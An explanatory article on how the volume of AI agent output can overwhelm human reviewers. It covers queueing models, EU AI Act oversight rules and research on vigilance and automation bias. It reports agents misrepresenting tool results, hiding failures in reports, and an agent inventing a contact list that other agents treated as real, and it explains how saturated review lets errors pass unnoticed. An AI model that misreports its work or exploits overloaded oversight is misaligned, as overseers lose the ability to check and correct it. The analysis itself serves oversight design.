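# Information overload and human review capacity for AI agent outputs

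## What does a person reviewing an AI agent's work have to do?

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can take in and use in the time they have. The idea is older than AI and applies to any job in which someone must read before deciding. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. Organisations that use agents often have a person approve payments, read code changes or check reports. Agents can produce work for review faster than people can examine it. The number of outputs a team can examine properly in a given time is its review capacity, which limits how much control the team has.

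### What agents hand to people

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the agent's loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person answers. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

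A review item is anything that reaches a person for judgement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists what common kinds of agent do, which is a fair guide to what people have to review. Customer-service agents process refunds and open tickets. Finance agents extract figures from invoices, flag anomalies and route payments for approval. Coding agents write and test code, then create a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase that waits for someone to accept it. Research agents deliver finished reports. These items vary greatly in size, so any count of "items per hour" averages over large differences. A refund may need one look at an order history, while a large pull request can take an afternoon.

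Review requests also come from different sources, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). An application's designers can specify in advance that certain actions need review. An agent can send a request when its instructions are unclear, and the orchestrator (the software that coordinates several agents) then determines whether the request goes to a person. The orchestrator can also start a review itself when it detects a pattern such as unusual behaviour or rising cost.

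Fixed checkpoints at least occur whether or not the model detects a problem. If requests for human input depend on the agent's own uncertainty, none is made when the agent is confidently wrong, and users do encounter this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. One estimated that 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong and said its confident tone gave no hint of which ones.

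### Checking one item

Suppose an agent has read an invoice, matched it to a purchase order and requested approval to pay a supplier €18,000. The reviewer first has to understand which account will receive the money, whether this is one payment or the first of several, and what clicking "approve" will do. The reviewer also needs to know who gave the agent this task, what it has done so far, and whether the supplier's bank details changed last week. The reviewer then has to open the invoice and the order, because the agent's description of them may be wrong. Finally, the reviewer has to consider the consequences of approving or refusing. The bank may not be able to recover a mistaken payment, and a mistaken refusal leaves the supplier without money the firm owes.

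Reviewers have good reasons to open the documents, although this is the easiest step to skip. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research in which agents called real tools with wrong parameters, misrepresented what a tool had returned, or produced reports that concealed failures. Reviewers therefore also need to check the explanation attached to a request, even if it is tidy.

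Mitchell and colleagues also write that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, follow a plan with many steps, move between scattered sources, and keep track of the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions. They add that current interfaces do not support this work. Theirs is a position paper that bases this description on research on automation and human attention, and it does not establish how long a good check takes.

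Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed an unusual group, heavy users, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. One developer reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Another first looks over the whole change, then goes to the most important parts, then to the details. A third wanted to make a change as small as a font size, but spent quite a while working out the code because the agent had written it. When a developer has the agent fix a bug, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to go through it again.

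The same developers are less strict when little is at stake. The one who struggled with the font size lets agents "run wild" on prototypes that only have to work in a demonstration. How much review is enough therefore depends on what the code, payment or report will be used for.

### Before, during and after

A person can approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them, monitor the agent while it works, and audit the work afterward.

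Approval is the only one of these that can stop a harmful step before it happens. The agent has to wait, and the reviewer has to judge a proposal without seeing its results. Approval also works only if the request arrives before the agent acts, for example before it sends an email. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request that follows an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

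Monitoring means following the trace or action log as it grows, with the power to pause or stop the agent. In principle this catches mistakes early, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did it, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which agents finish so quickly that there is little to watch. That explanation would not apply to an agent that runs for hours. In long runs, some developers noticed trouble only from rough cues, such as an abnormally long run time. Stepping in was also awkward. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

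An audit has the most evidence to work with, because the whole trace and the results are available. It can also reveal faults that no single step shows. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine in 2025. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who prompted it for them, and after a month the machine had lost money. The paper stresses that the failure did not lie in any one erroneous output. Someone reading the month's trace could see it plainly. But an audit comes too late to prevent actions that cannot be undone.

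Code review is both an audit and an approval. The developer reads the change after the agent has finished writing it but before it enters the shared codebase, so they can check the completed work and still reject it before it has any effect. Few other kinds of work allow this. For example, a refund or an email takes effect as soon as the agent issues it.

People also do a lot of work before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers wrote lists of things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and broke tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, partly to reduce later review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, states that people cannot approve every action. It describes approval, monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems as options, and bases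 the choice on an action's risk and reversibility.

### Why organisations keep a person there

The simplest reason for human review is that agents fail in ways their builders did not foresee. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, nobody can list and test every sequence of actions in advance. They find that policymakers and companies give three purposes for human oversight: to prevent harmful operations, to put ethical priorities into practice and to comply with the law. *Agent-Native Applications* adds that sometimes only a person knows what the task was meant to achieve, and that a short question early on saves hours of effort in the wrong direction.

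A firm cannot dismiss or sue an agent, and Reid and colleagues argue that some identifiable party should be accountable for each agent's actions, as a manager is for a team's. Their consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups also suggest that agents are usable partly because people review their work. As of mid-2026, firms mostly used their internal agents for work whose output a person could review or, for code, a program could verify.

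Firms use agents to save labour, and every check uses up some of the labour saved. *Agent-Native Applications* also warns that very frequent or hurried review requests lower the quality of the review, because of what researchers call approval fatigue.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, human oversight of some AI systems will be a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the main provision. Providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. Some the provider builds in; others it leaves to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

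- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

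For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee in an hour. A provider can satisfy the last item on the list with a button, but understanding and interpretation take time, and the phrase "necessary support" is the closest either article comes to guaranteeing that time.

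These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms both dates, and the European Commission says the earlier one covers employment, education and critical infrastructure, while the later one covers lifts and toys. The lawmakers said they made the change because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Papers that still give August 2026 follow the old timetable. Systems already in use before the new dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must ensure that theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

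The duties also will not apply to every agent. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but they classify a customer-service agent that way only if it contributes to decisions on credit or insurance.

Nannini and colleagues also relay the legal scholar Fink's worry that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. The provider determines what the screen shows and the employer determines how many requests arrive, but the reviewer's name is on the approval. The Act formally works against this by requiring the provider to make oversight possible and the deployer to equip the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues think that in practice the burden falls almost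 entirely on users who lack the means to carry it. Reid and colleagues would make the accountable party answer for the business process and its safeguards as well as the agent's actions, a role that fits a manager with power over the workload much better than the person working through the queue.

### How much a team can review

Whether a reviewer had a real chance to prevent a failure depends largely on how fast items arrived compared with the team's review capacity. Review capacity is the rate at which the team can properly check items, so someone can click "approve" several hundred times an hour without adding to it. The team's utilisation is the arrival rate divided by review capacity. At a utilisation of 0.5, the reviewers could handle twice the load, and above 1, items arrive faster than the team can examine them. Oversight saturation occurs when agents keep producing more than people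 can scrutinise and review continues in form only.

A hypothetical firm runs 40 agents, which together send 240 items an hour to 12 reviewers. A careful check takes 4 minutes on average, so each reviewer can check 15 items an hour and the whole team 180, if they work without breaks or interruptions. One item in 200 is unsound, and a reviewer who checked it carefully would reject it.

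## How can review fail when every item looks acceptable?

This firm's utilisation is 240 divided by 180, or about 1.33, so its reviewers cannot check every item properly. A reviewer may approve an unsound payment because they had no time to open the invoice. More reviewers or fewer items would help with that. But the firm can also lose money through hundreds of payments that are each sound, and spending longer on each one would not prevent that loss.

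### Missed items and missed patterns

Suppose some of the agents handle customer complaints. A refund of €100 or more needs a manager's signature, but a reviewer can approve anything smaller. Over a month the agents propose 400 refunds of between €90 and €99, when the firm used to pay about 40. Each one has a real customer, a real order and a believable complaint. This can happen without anyone planning it, perhaps because offers of about €95 settle complaints quickly and the agents now make them whenever a customer is unhappy. The 360 extra refunds cost the firm about €34,000.

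A reviewer would approve any one of these refunds after four minutes or forty, because the firm's rules allow a €95 refund for a believable complaint. The problem is how many refunds there are and how close they are to the limit, and a reviewer can't see either from a single request. Each of the 12 reviewers gets fewer than two of these refunds per working day, among about 160 items. To find the pattern, someone has to compare refunds across the whole team, using a summary of many traces rather than a closer look at each request.

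Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They want to find out afterwards which agent caused a failure, and they conclude that in such cases they can only attribute it to all the participating agents together. A reviewer has the same difficulty beforehand, since refusing any one of the 400 refunds would have saved the firm €95. The Gradient Institute, the Australian research group where Reid and colleagues work, also argues that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe, so one has to look at how the agents interact.

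The refund example is hypothetical, but the office vending machine that Claude ran lost money in much the same way, through many small discounts. Other real cases are mixed. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list for an event. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist.

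The invented list was a bad item that a careful reviewer could have caught. But creating a file, searching a mailbox and asking a colleague for a document are ordinary steps. A reviewer who joined on the second day and saw only those requests would have had little reason to refuse any of them.

Giving reviewers more time per item therefore helps them catch problems in individual items but does almost nothing to help them notice patterns across items. The time available for each item depends on how many are in the queue.

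### How a queue builds up

Take one of the 12 reviewers, who can check 15 items an hour. If an item arrived exactly every five minutes and every check took exactly four, no item would wait. But agents finish their work at irregular times, and some checks take much longer than others. Three items may arrive while the reviewer is busy with a long contract, and then none for half an hour. The reviewer can't use that half-hour to check items that haven't arrived yet. Items therefore wait even if the reviewer is idle for part of the day.

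A simple model gives W, the average time in hours from an item's arrival to the decision. Items arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ an hour. The time each check takes follows an exponential distribution with an average of four minutes, which means that the time already spent on a check doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

The average number of items with the reviewer at any moment is then λW. This is Little's law, and it holds for almost any stable queue: if 12 items arrive an hour and each stays for a third of an hour, there are 4 present on average. A new item has to wait for all of those, at 1/15 of an hour each, and then for its own check. So W = (λW + 1)/15, and solving for W gives

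W = 1/(15 − λ).

At 12 items an hour, an item spends an average of 16 minutes waiting and 4 being checked, or 20 minutes in total. The average total rises to 60 minutes at 14 items an hour and to two hours at 14.5. Even at 14, the reviewer is still idle for an average of 4 minutes in every hour. A manager who tries to eliminate that idle time by giving reviewers just enough work to fill the day will make everyone wait much longer.

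The waits also depend on how much the checks vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a check begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average length of a check.

Here ρ is utilisation, and c² is the variance of check times divided by the square of the average check time. In the simple model c² is 1. If every check took exactly four minutes, c² would be 0, and the wait at 12 items an hour would fall from 16 minutes to 8. If most items were quick refunds and a few were very large pull requests, c² might be 4, and the wait would be 40 minutes with the same number of items and the same average check time. Waits also get longer when items arrive in bursts, for example when all 40 agents start work at nine in the morning.

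In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can reduce the average time per task yet make tasks wait longer, because errors that escape review come back later as correction work for the same people. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and then takes over two hours to fix. Including these repairs, the average task takes 51 minutes instead of 60. Even so, if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional long repair delays everything behind it. AI shortens the waits only if more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, when people working by hand would be close to their limit. The paper is purely theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism doesn't depend on unusual conditions.

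The firm can make its waits much shorter without hiring anyone by putting all 12 reviewers on one shared queue, so that no item waits behind a long contract while another reviewer sits idle. Under the simple model's assumptions, the average time from arrival to decision would be under 5 minutes at 144 items an hour (12 per reviewer) and about 8 minutes at 168 (14 per reviewer). Because waits stay short until the team is very close to capacity, the firm gets less warning that it is about to run out of capacity. A shared queue also spreads the €95 refunds among 12 people, so they are less likely to be noticed than if one person handled all refunds.

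### When more arrives than the team can check

When 180 or more items arrive an hour, the average wait is no longer stable. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that include AI, models the backlog step by step, adding new arrivals to the previous backlog and subtracting the number people can review, with a minimum of zero. The firm receives 240 items an hour and can review 180, so the backlog grows by 60 an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour day. An item that arrives at the end of the first day waits behind 2 hours and 40 minutes of work for the whole team. If the agents stop overnight and nothing else changes, the backlog after five days is 2,400 items, which is more than 13 hours of work.

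*AI Space Physics* states a necessary condition that average arrivals must not exceed capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo require them to be strictly lower, which is the right condition when arrivals are random. At a utilisation of exactly 1, the team needs all its working time to keep up, but it is idle whenever the queue happens to be empty and can never make up that time.

A temporary surge is much less serious than sustained overload. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) measures arriving work and the team's capacity in hours of review time. He proves that if the work never exceeds capacity by more than a fixed total over any stretch of time, the backlog can't exceed its starting level plus that total. If more work arrives on average than the team can handle, the backlog grows without bound. A team that normally uses 80% of its capacity can therefore recover from a morning surge by the next day.

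Measuring the workload in hours also reveals overload that a count of items would miss. Suppose the firm received only 150 items an hour, for a utilisation of 0.83. If the agents began to write longer pull requests and the average check went from four minutes to six, the team's capacity would drop to 120 items an hour and its utilisation would rise to 1.25, even though the number of items had not changed.

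Naito focuses mainly on institutions that must accept submissions from anyone, where the number of items can also jump. He reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Unlike a patent office, a firm that runs its own agents can limit submissions by turning some agents off. A growing backlog gives it a reason to do so, because suppliers complain about late payments and developers complain about unreviewed code. So as long as reviewers keep checking properly, people will soon notice when there are too few of them.

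### What happens if reviewers hurry

Suppose instead that the manager tells the reviewers to clear each day's items by the end of the day. Twelve people have 5,760 minutes in an eight-hour day, and 1,920 items arrive, so each item gets 3 minutes instead of 4. Naito defines the coverage ratio as capacity divided by the work that arrives. Here it is 0.75, so the team can either leave a quarter of the items unreviewed or give each one three-quarters of the time it needs.

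To see what this costs, one has to assume something about how the chance of catching a bad item depends on the time spent. Let that chance be

1 − e^(−t/2.5),

where t is the number of minutes. In this formula a reviewer who has not found the fault yet is always equally likely to find it in the next few seconds. The chance is 63% after 2.5 minutes and 80% after 4. Even the normal four-minute check therefore misses about one bad item in five, because some faults take longer to find than the average check lasts.

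One item in 200 is bad. If the reviewers divide their time equally and never reject a sound item, the results are:

| Items an hour | Minutes per item | Bad items a day | Caught | Missed | Share of all items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.40% |
| 240 | 3 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0.35% |
| 480 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 0.23% |
| 960 | 0.75 | 38.4 | 10.0 | 28.4 | 0.13% |

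Going from 240 items an hour to 480 doubles the number of bad items, but the reviewers miss about 3.6 times as many, because each one is also more likely to get through. The reviewers catch 8.7 a day instead of 6.7. With this curve they could never catch more than about 11.5 a day, however many arrived, so nearly all the extra bad items end up in the firm's accounts or code.

Better agents don't necessarily solve this. If the agents doubled their output and halved their error rate to one in 400, they would still produce 9.6 bad items a day, but reviewers would have only 1.5 minutes per item and would miss 5.3 of the bad ones instead of 2.9. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 730 to keep the number missed at 2.9. Naito similarly argues that if a review agency receives three times as many applications and better screening halves its error rate, it still approves 50% more harmful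 ones.

### How far this depends on the curve

The curve is an assumption about a hypothetical firm. For real reviewers, it would differ between refunds and pull requests. Bartolucci and Vivo use the same shape in their model, with an added floor for errors that no amount of review can catch. They chose it as a simple way to express that review helps and that each further minute helps less, and did not fit it to data.

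So it is worth trying other assumptions to see what survives:

| Assumption about bad items | Missed a day at 240 an hour | Missed a day at 480 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The original curve | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Reviewers can never catch 10% of them | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| The first minute only goes on understanding the request | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Faults take twice as long to find | 5.3 | 14.2 |
| Faults take 1 minute to find on average, not 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
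| Reviewers catch 80% within 90 seconds and no more after that | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The number missed at 480 items an hour ranges from 3.8 to 15.7, so the original 10.5 is not a reliable forecast. But the number at least doubles in every row, because there are twice as many bad items and reviewers can't miss a smaller share unless they check better with less time. How far it rises beyond double depends on whether the second and third minutes of checking matter. In the last row they don't, so hurrying causes no additional misses. That may well be realistic for simple refunds, but I would not expect it for a large code change.

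Some evidence from outside AI supports the idea that reviewers with less time become more lenient. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. The study found that after promotion they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less valid on average. This evidence does not help to choose between the rows of the table.

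The calculation also divides the time equally, but sensible reviewers would glance at each item and spend their time on the suspicious ones. Suppose that at 480 items an hour they check only the most suspicious quarter, for 6 minutes each, and approve the rest unread. If that quarter contains three-quarters of the bad items, they miss 6.1 a day under the original curve, compared with 10.5 when they divide their time equally. If their suspicions are no better than chance, the quarter contains only a quarter of the bad items and they miss 14.8. The two methods break even when it contains about half. Selective checking therefore helps when bad items look wrong. It works less well when an agent writes a confident, tidy explanation for a bad payment, because the reviewer's first impression comes largely from that explanation.

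Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a reviewer should do in this position, if the aim is to keep down both the damage from errors and the delay to everyone else in the queue. The answer is to skip every item whose probability of error is below a threshold:

threshold = cost of a minute's delay to the queue ÷ (reviewer's skill × damage from an escaped error).

Above the threshold, the reviewer should spend more time the riskier an item looks. Each minute spent on an item holds up more work when the queue is long, so the threshold rises as the team gets busier. In one of the paper's examples, the AI starts producing risky drafts more often. These need more checking, which makes the queue longer, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer no longer checks drafts with a one-in-four chance of error. The numbers again come from assumed values, but the example shows that review can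 become weaker just when there are more errors to catch, even if every reviewer behaves sensibly.

All of this treats the last item of the day like the first, which experiments on sustained attention give good reason to doubt.

### Why nobody notices

Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report, define oversight saturation as a state in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention and produces automation bias and "consent fatigue", in which repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They attribute this mainly to the speed and scale of agents' work, which compounds with the number of agents. According to the report, reviewers trust the output too much and stop keeping their own understanding of the task, and some disengage altogether. Over time, they may lose the skills they would need to do the job properly.

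The definition combines overload with people's reactions to it, but it is useful to keep the two apart. The reviewers in the calculation above are neither biased nor tired, and they try equally hard on every item. At 480 items an hour, they still miss more than half the bad ones because they have only 90 seconds for each. Tiredness and lost skills would make them miss more. A reviewer who has lost some skill needs longer than the curve's 2.5 minutes to find a typical fault, so the team's real capacity falls while the number of staff stays the same. Someone can also flood reviewers with items on purpose.

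Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can exist long before any particular failure gets through. At 480 items an hour, for example, the hypothetical firm's queue is empty every evening and approvals are on time. Reviewers reject more items than before, so the manager can cite 8.7 catches a day as proof that review works. The override rate, the share of items that reviewers reject or change, has fallen from 0.35% to 0.23%, but the manager could easily conclude that the agents have improved.

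The firm's utilisation figure may be wrong too. If it estimates the team's capacity from the number of items reviewed last week, it will get 480 an hour and a utilisation of 1. With a proper four-minute check of each item, utilisation is 2.67. Hurried approvals count towards the capacity estimate, so it rises whenever reviewers cut corners. A record of dwell time, the time a reviewer spends on an item before deciding, would at least show that the average had dropped from 4 minutes to 90 seconds.

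Complaints won't reveal much either. A supplier will call the same day if a reviewer wrongly refuses its payment, but may say nothing if it receives €18,000 twice. Reviewers therefore hear about their mistaken refusals far more often than about their mistaken approvals, which teaches them to approve.

Even a suspicious manager who checked some approved items would probably find nothing wrong and conclude that review was fine. At 240 items an hour, about 0.15% of the approved items are bad. A manager who examined 50 of them at random and never made a mistake would have roughly a 7% chance of finding at least one bad item. At 480 an hour, the chance is still only about 13%.

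Naito describes the same thing at the level of a whole institution. When it gets more work than it can review, people keep approving items and reporting normal throughput, so from outside the institution appears to function. He suggests that some reviewers will approve or reject items in batches with little examination, while others will judge by an applicant's reputation instead of the content. He presents this as a consequence of his theory and does not measure how often it happens.

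How long the overload goes unnoticed depends on what happens to the missed items. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, they come back as work for the same team, which makes the overload visible. If each missed item at our firm took two hours to put right, the 10.5 missed each day at 480 items an hour would take 21 of the team's 96 daily working hours, and the manager would certainly notice. Faulty code often comes back like this, because the program stops working and a developer has to repair it. An overpayment may not come back until an auditor finds it, and the €95 refunds may never come back, because each was within the rules.

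## What happens to people's judgement when they review in bulk?

These calculations account for the 12 reviewers' limited time, but assume that they stay equally alert all day and never let earlier items affect how they judge the next one. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how real people struggle to do this, in the laboratory and among radar operators, airport screeners, pilots and doctors. Almost none of that work involved AI agents, so its relevance depends on how closely each task resembles reviewing an agent's work.

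### Watching for something rare

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Observers spent two hours watching a thin line move in steps like the hand of a clock, looking for an occasional double jump. They detected far fewer jumps as the first half-hour went on, then got worse more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the drop at about 10% after 30 minutes. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

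An observer who detects fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary events, or may have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these causes by counting false alarms as well as correct detections, or hits. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, for example 0 for 50% and 0.84 for 80%. The theory also describes the observer's criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a signal.

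Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of bad items and 5% of sound ones in the morning, so d′ is about 2.5. In the afternoon, they reject only 60% of bad items. If they also reject fewer sound items, 1.3%, d′ is still about 2.5 and they have only become more reluctant to reject items. If they still reject 5% of sound items, d′ has dropped to about 1.9 and they have become worse at recognising bad items.

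*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of these experiments. Observers usually become more reluctant to report signals as a session goes on, but researchers still disagree about whether their sensitivity also falls. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. The average effect size was 0.71, where effect size is the difference between scores at the start and end of a session divided by a measure of their random variation. For kinds of task with at least five conditions, the averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.91. Critics later pointed out that observers in many experiments raise almost no false alarms. Their false-alarm rate can hardly fall further, so a growing reluctance to report signals looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate agree that this can distort results,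 but they think dismissing the loss of sensitivity altogether is unwarranted.

The growing reluctance may partly be a sensible adjustment. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggested that observers at first expect too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how many occur. A new reviewer who expects one payment in 20 to be wrong will become more lenient after learning that the figure is one in 200.

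Mackworth's clock differs from a queue of tickets in that a double jump is over in an instant, while an invoice stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over a session when the signals stay visible. Laboratory events also come much faster. The National Academies chapter gives 5 and 30 events a minute as examples of slow and fast rates, whereas each reviewer at the hypothetical firm gets 20 items an hour, or 40 when the load doubles. Some complex tasks also produce little decline. In one series of experiments, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and got hardly any worse, although they missed many signals throughout.

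The vigilance decrement is therefore a weak reason to expect worse approvals in the afternoon than in the morning, but a much better reason to doubt that someone can watch a running agent for two hours and notice the one deletion among hundreds of routine steps. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Reviewers of agents' work often get little feedback, because mistaken approvals cause few complaints.

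### When nearly every item is sound

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, wanted to know how rarity affects searches such as those for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. They had observers look for tools among other objects. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They also took much less time to decide that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

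This is closer to ticket review than Mackworth's clock is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments, where signals vanish, and screening, where images remain until the expert moves on. It reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North American breast screening, which is not far from the firm's one bad item in 200. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, not just the usual laboratory volunteers, and notes that researchers have had great difficulty reducing it.

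Part of the explanation is that a suspicious sign is less likely to indicate a real problem when problems are rare. Suppose a recent change of bank details is 20 times as common in bad payment requests as in sound ones. If half of all requests were bad, a request with this change would have a 95% chance of being bad. If one in 200 is bad, the chance is only 9% (odds of 20:199). A reviewer who approves such requests without further checks will be right ten times out of eleven, and will learn from experience to give the change little weight. Whether that is good judgement depends on the cost of a mistake. For an €18,000 transfer that the bank can't recover, a 9% chance of error easily justifies a phone call to the supplier.

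Reviewers' minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people from the general population search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. Haste probably contributes too, since observers in another experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. An undo button on an approval screen might therefore help reviewers correct some errors, but only those they had half-noticed.

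People miss a particular kind of target even more often when it almost never appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest kinds, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

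In a review queue, practice and expectation would combine in the same way. If the firm's bad items fell into ten equally common kinds, such as duplicate invoices and wrong currencies, each kind would appear in one item out of 2,000. A reviewer who handles 160 items a day would see a given kind about once every two and a half weeks.

A firm whose agents make fewer mistakes will nearly always have fewer get through, even though its reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. At the rates from the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, observers miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 images when 50% of the images contain one, and 3 of the 10 targets when 1% do. A catch rate measured while the agents were poor therefore overstates the share that the same reviewers will catch once the agents improve. The firm can't estimate by how much from the laboratory figures, because a tool in a noisy picture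 is visible in the image itself, while a duplicate payment may be visible only to someone who opens another record.

### Relying on an agent that is usually right

Unlike observers in these search experiments, who begin with an image and no opinion about it, a reviewer of an agent's work begins with a request to approve, usually with reasons attached. This also affects judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite anchoring experiments in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

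*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues, according to which automation bias produces errors of omission and commission. A reviewer makes an omission error when the agent fails to flag a duplicate invoice and the reviewer therefore doesn't look for one. A reviewer makes a commission error when the agent states that the bank details match and the reviewer approves, although the invoice on the screen shows a different account.

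A related problem is complacency, in which a person monitoring a system checks it too rarely and failures get through. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises the account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping problems in which people give less attention to checking the system. Both tend to increase under high workload, when users often decide consciously to rely on automation they know to be imperfect. A reviewer with 90 seconds per item is working under this kind of load.

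People are more likely to become complacent when a system performs well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which researchers varied how reliable the automation was. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even with an unreliable system they did worse than people doing the task by hand. The same paper notes that both experts and novices become complacent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, which is the kind of advice an agent nearly always gives when it asks for approval.

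*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses an extreme case from aviation, where systems fail once in every 10 million hours of use and their operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Today's agents are far less reliable. The developer who estimated that 10% of an agent's explanations were wrong had frequent reminders to stay suspicious. Complacency may therefore be a smaller problem with a mediocre coding agent than with a refund agent that has made no visible mistake for months.

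However, we can only call a reviewer complacent if we know how often they should have checked. If an agent is right 199 times out of 200 and a wrong refund costs €20, a reviewer who reads one request in ten may be using their time well. It is fairer to call reviewers complacent when they skip checks on items where an error would be expensive, or keep skipping checks after the agent's instructions or underlying model have changed. The agent's past reliability is weaker evidence after such a change, but the reviewer may see no difference on the screen.

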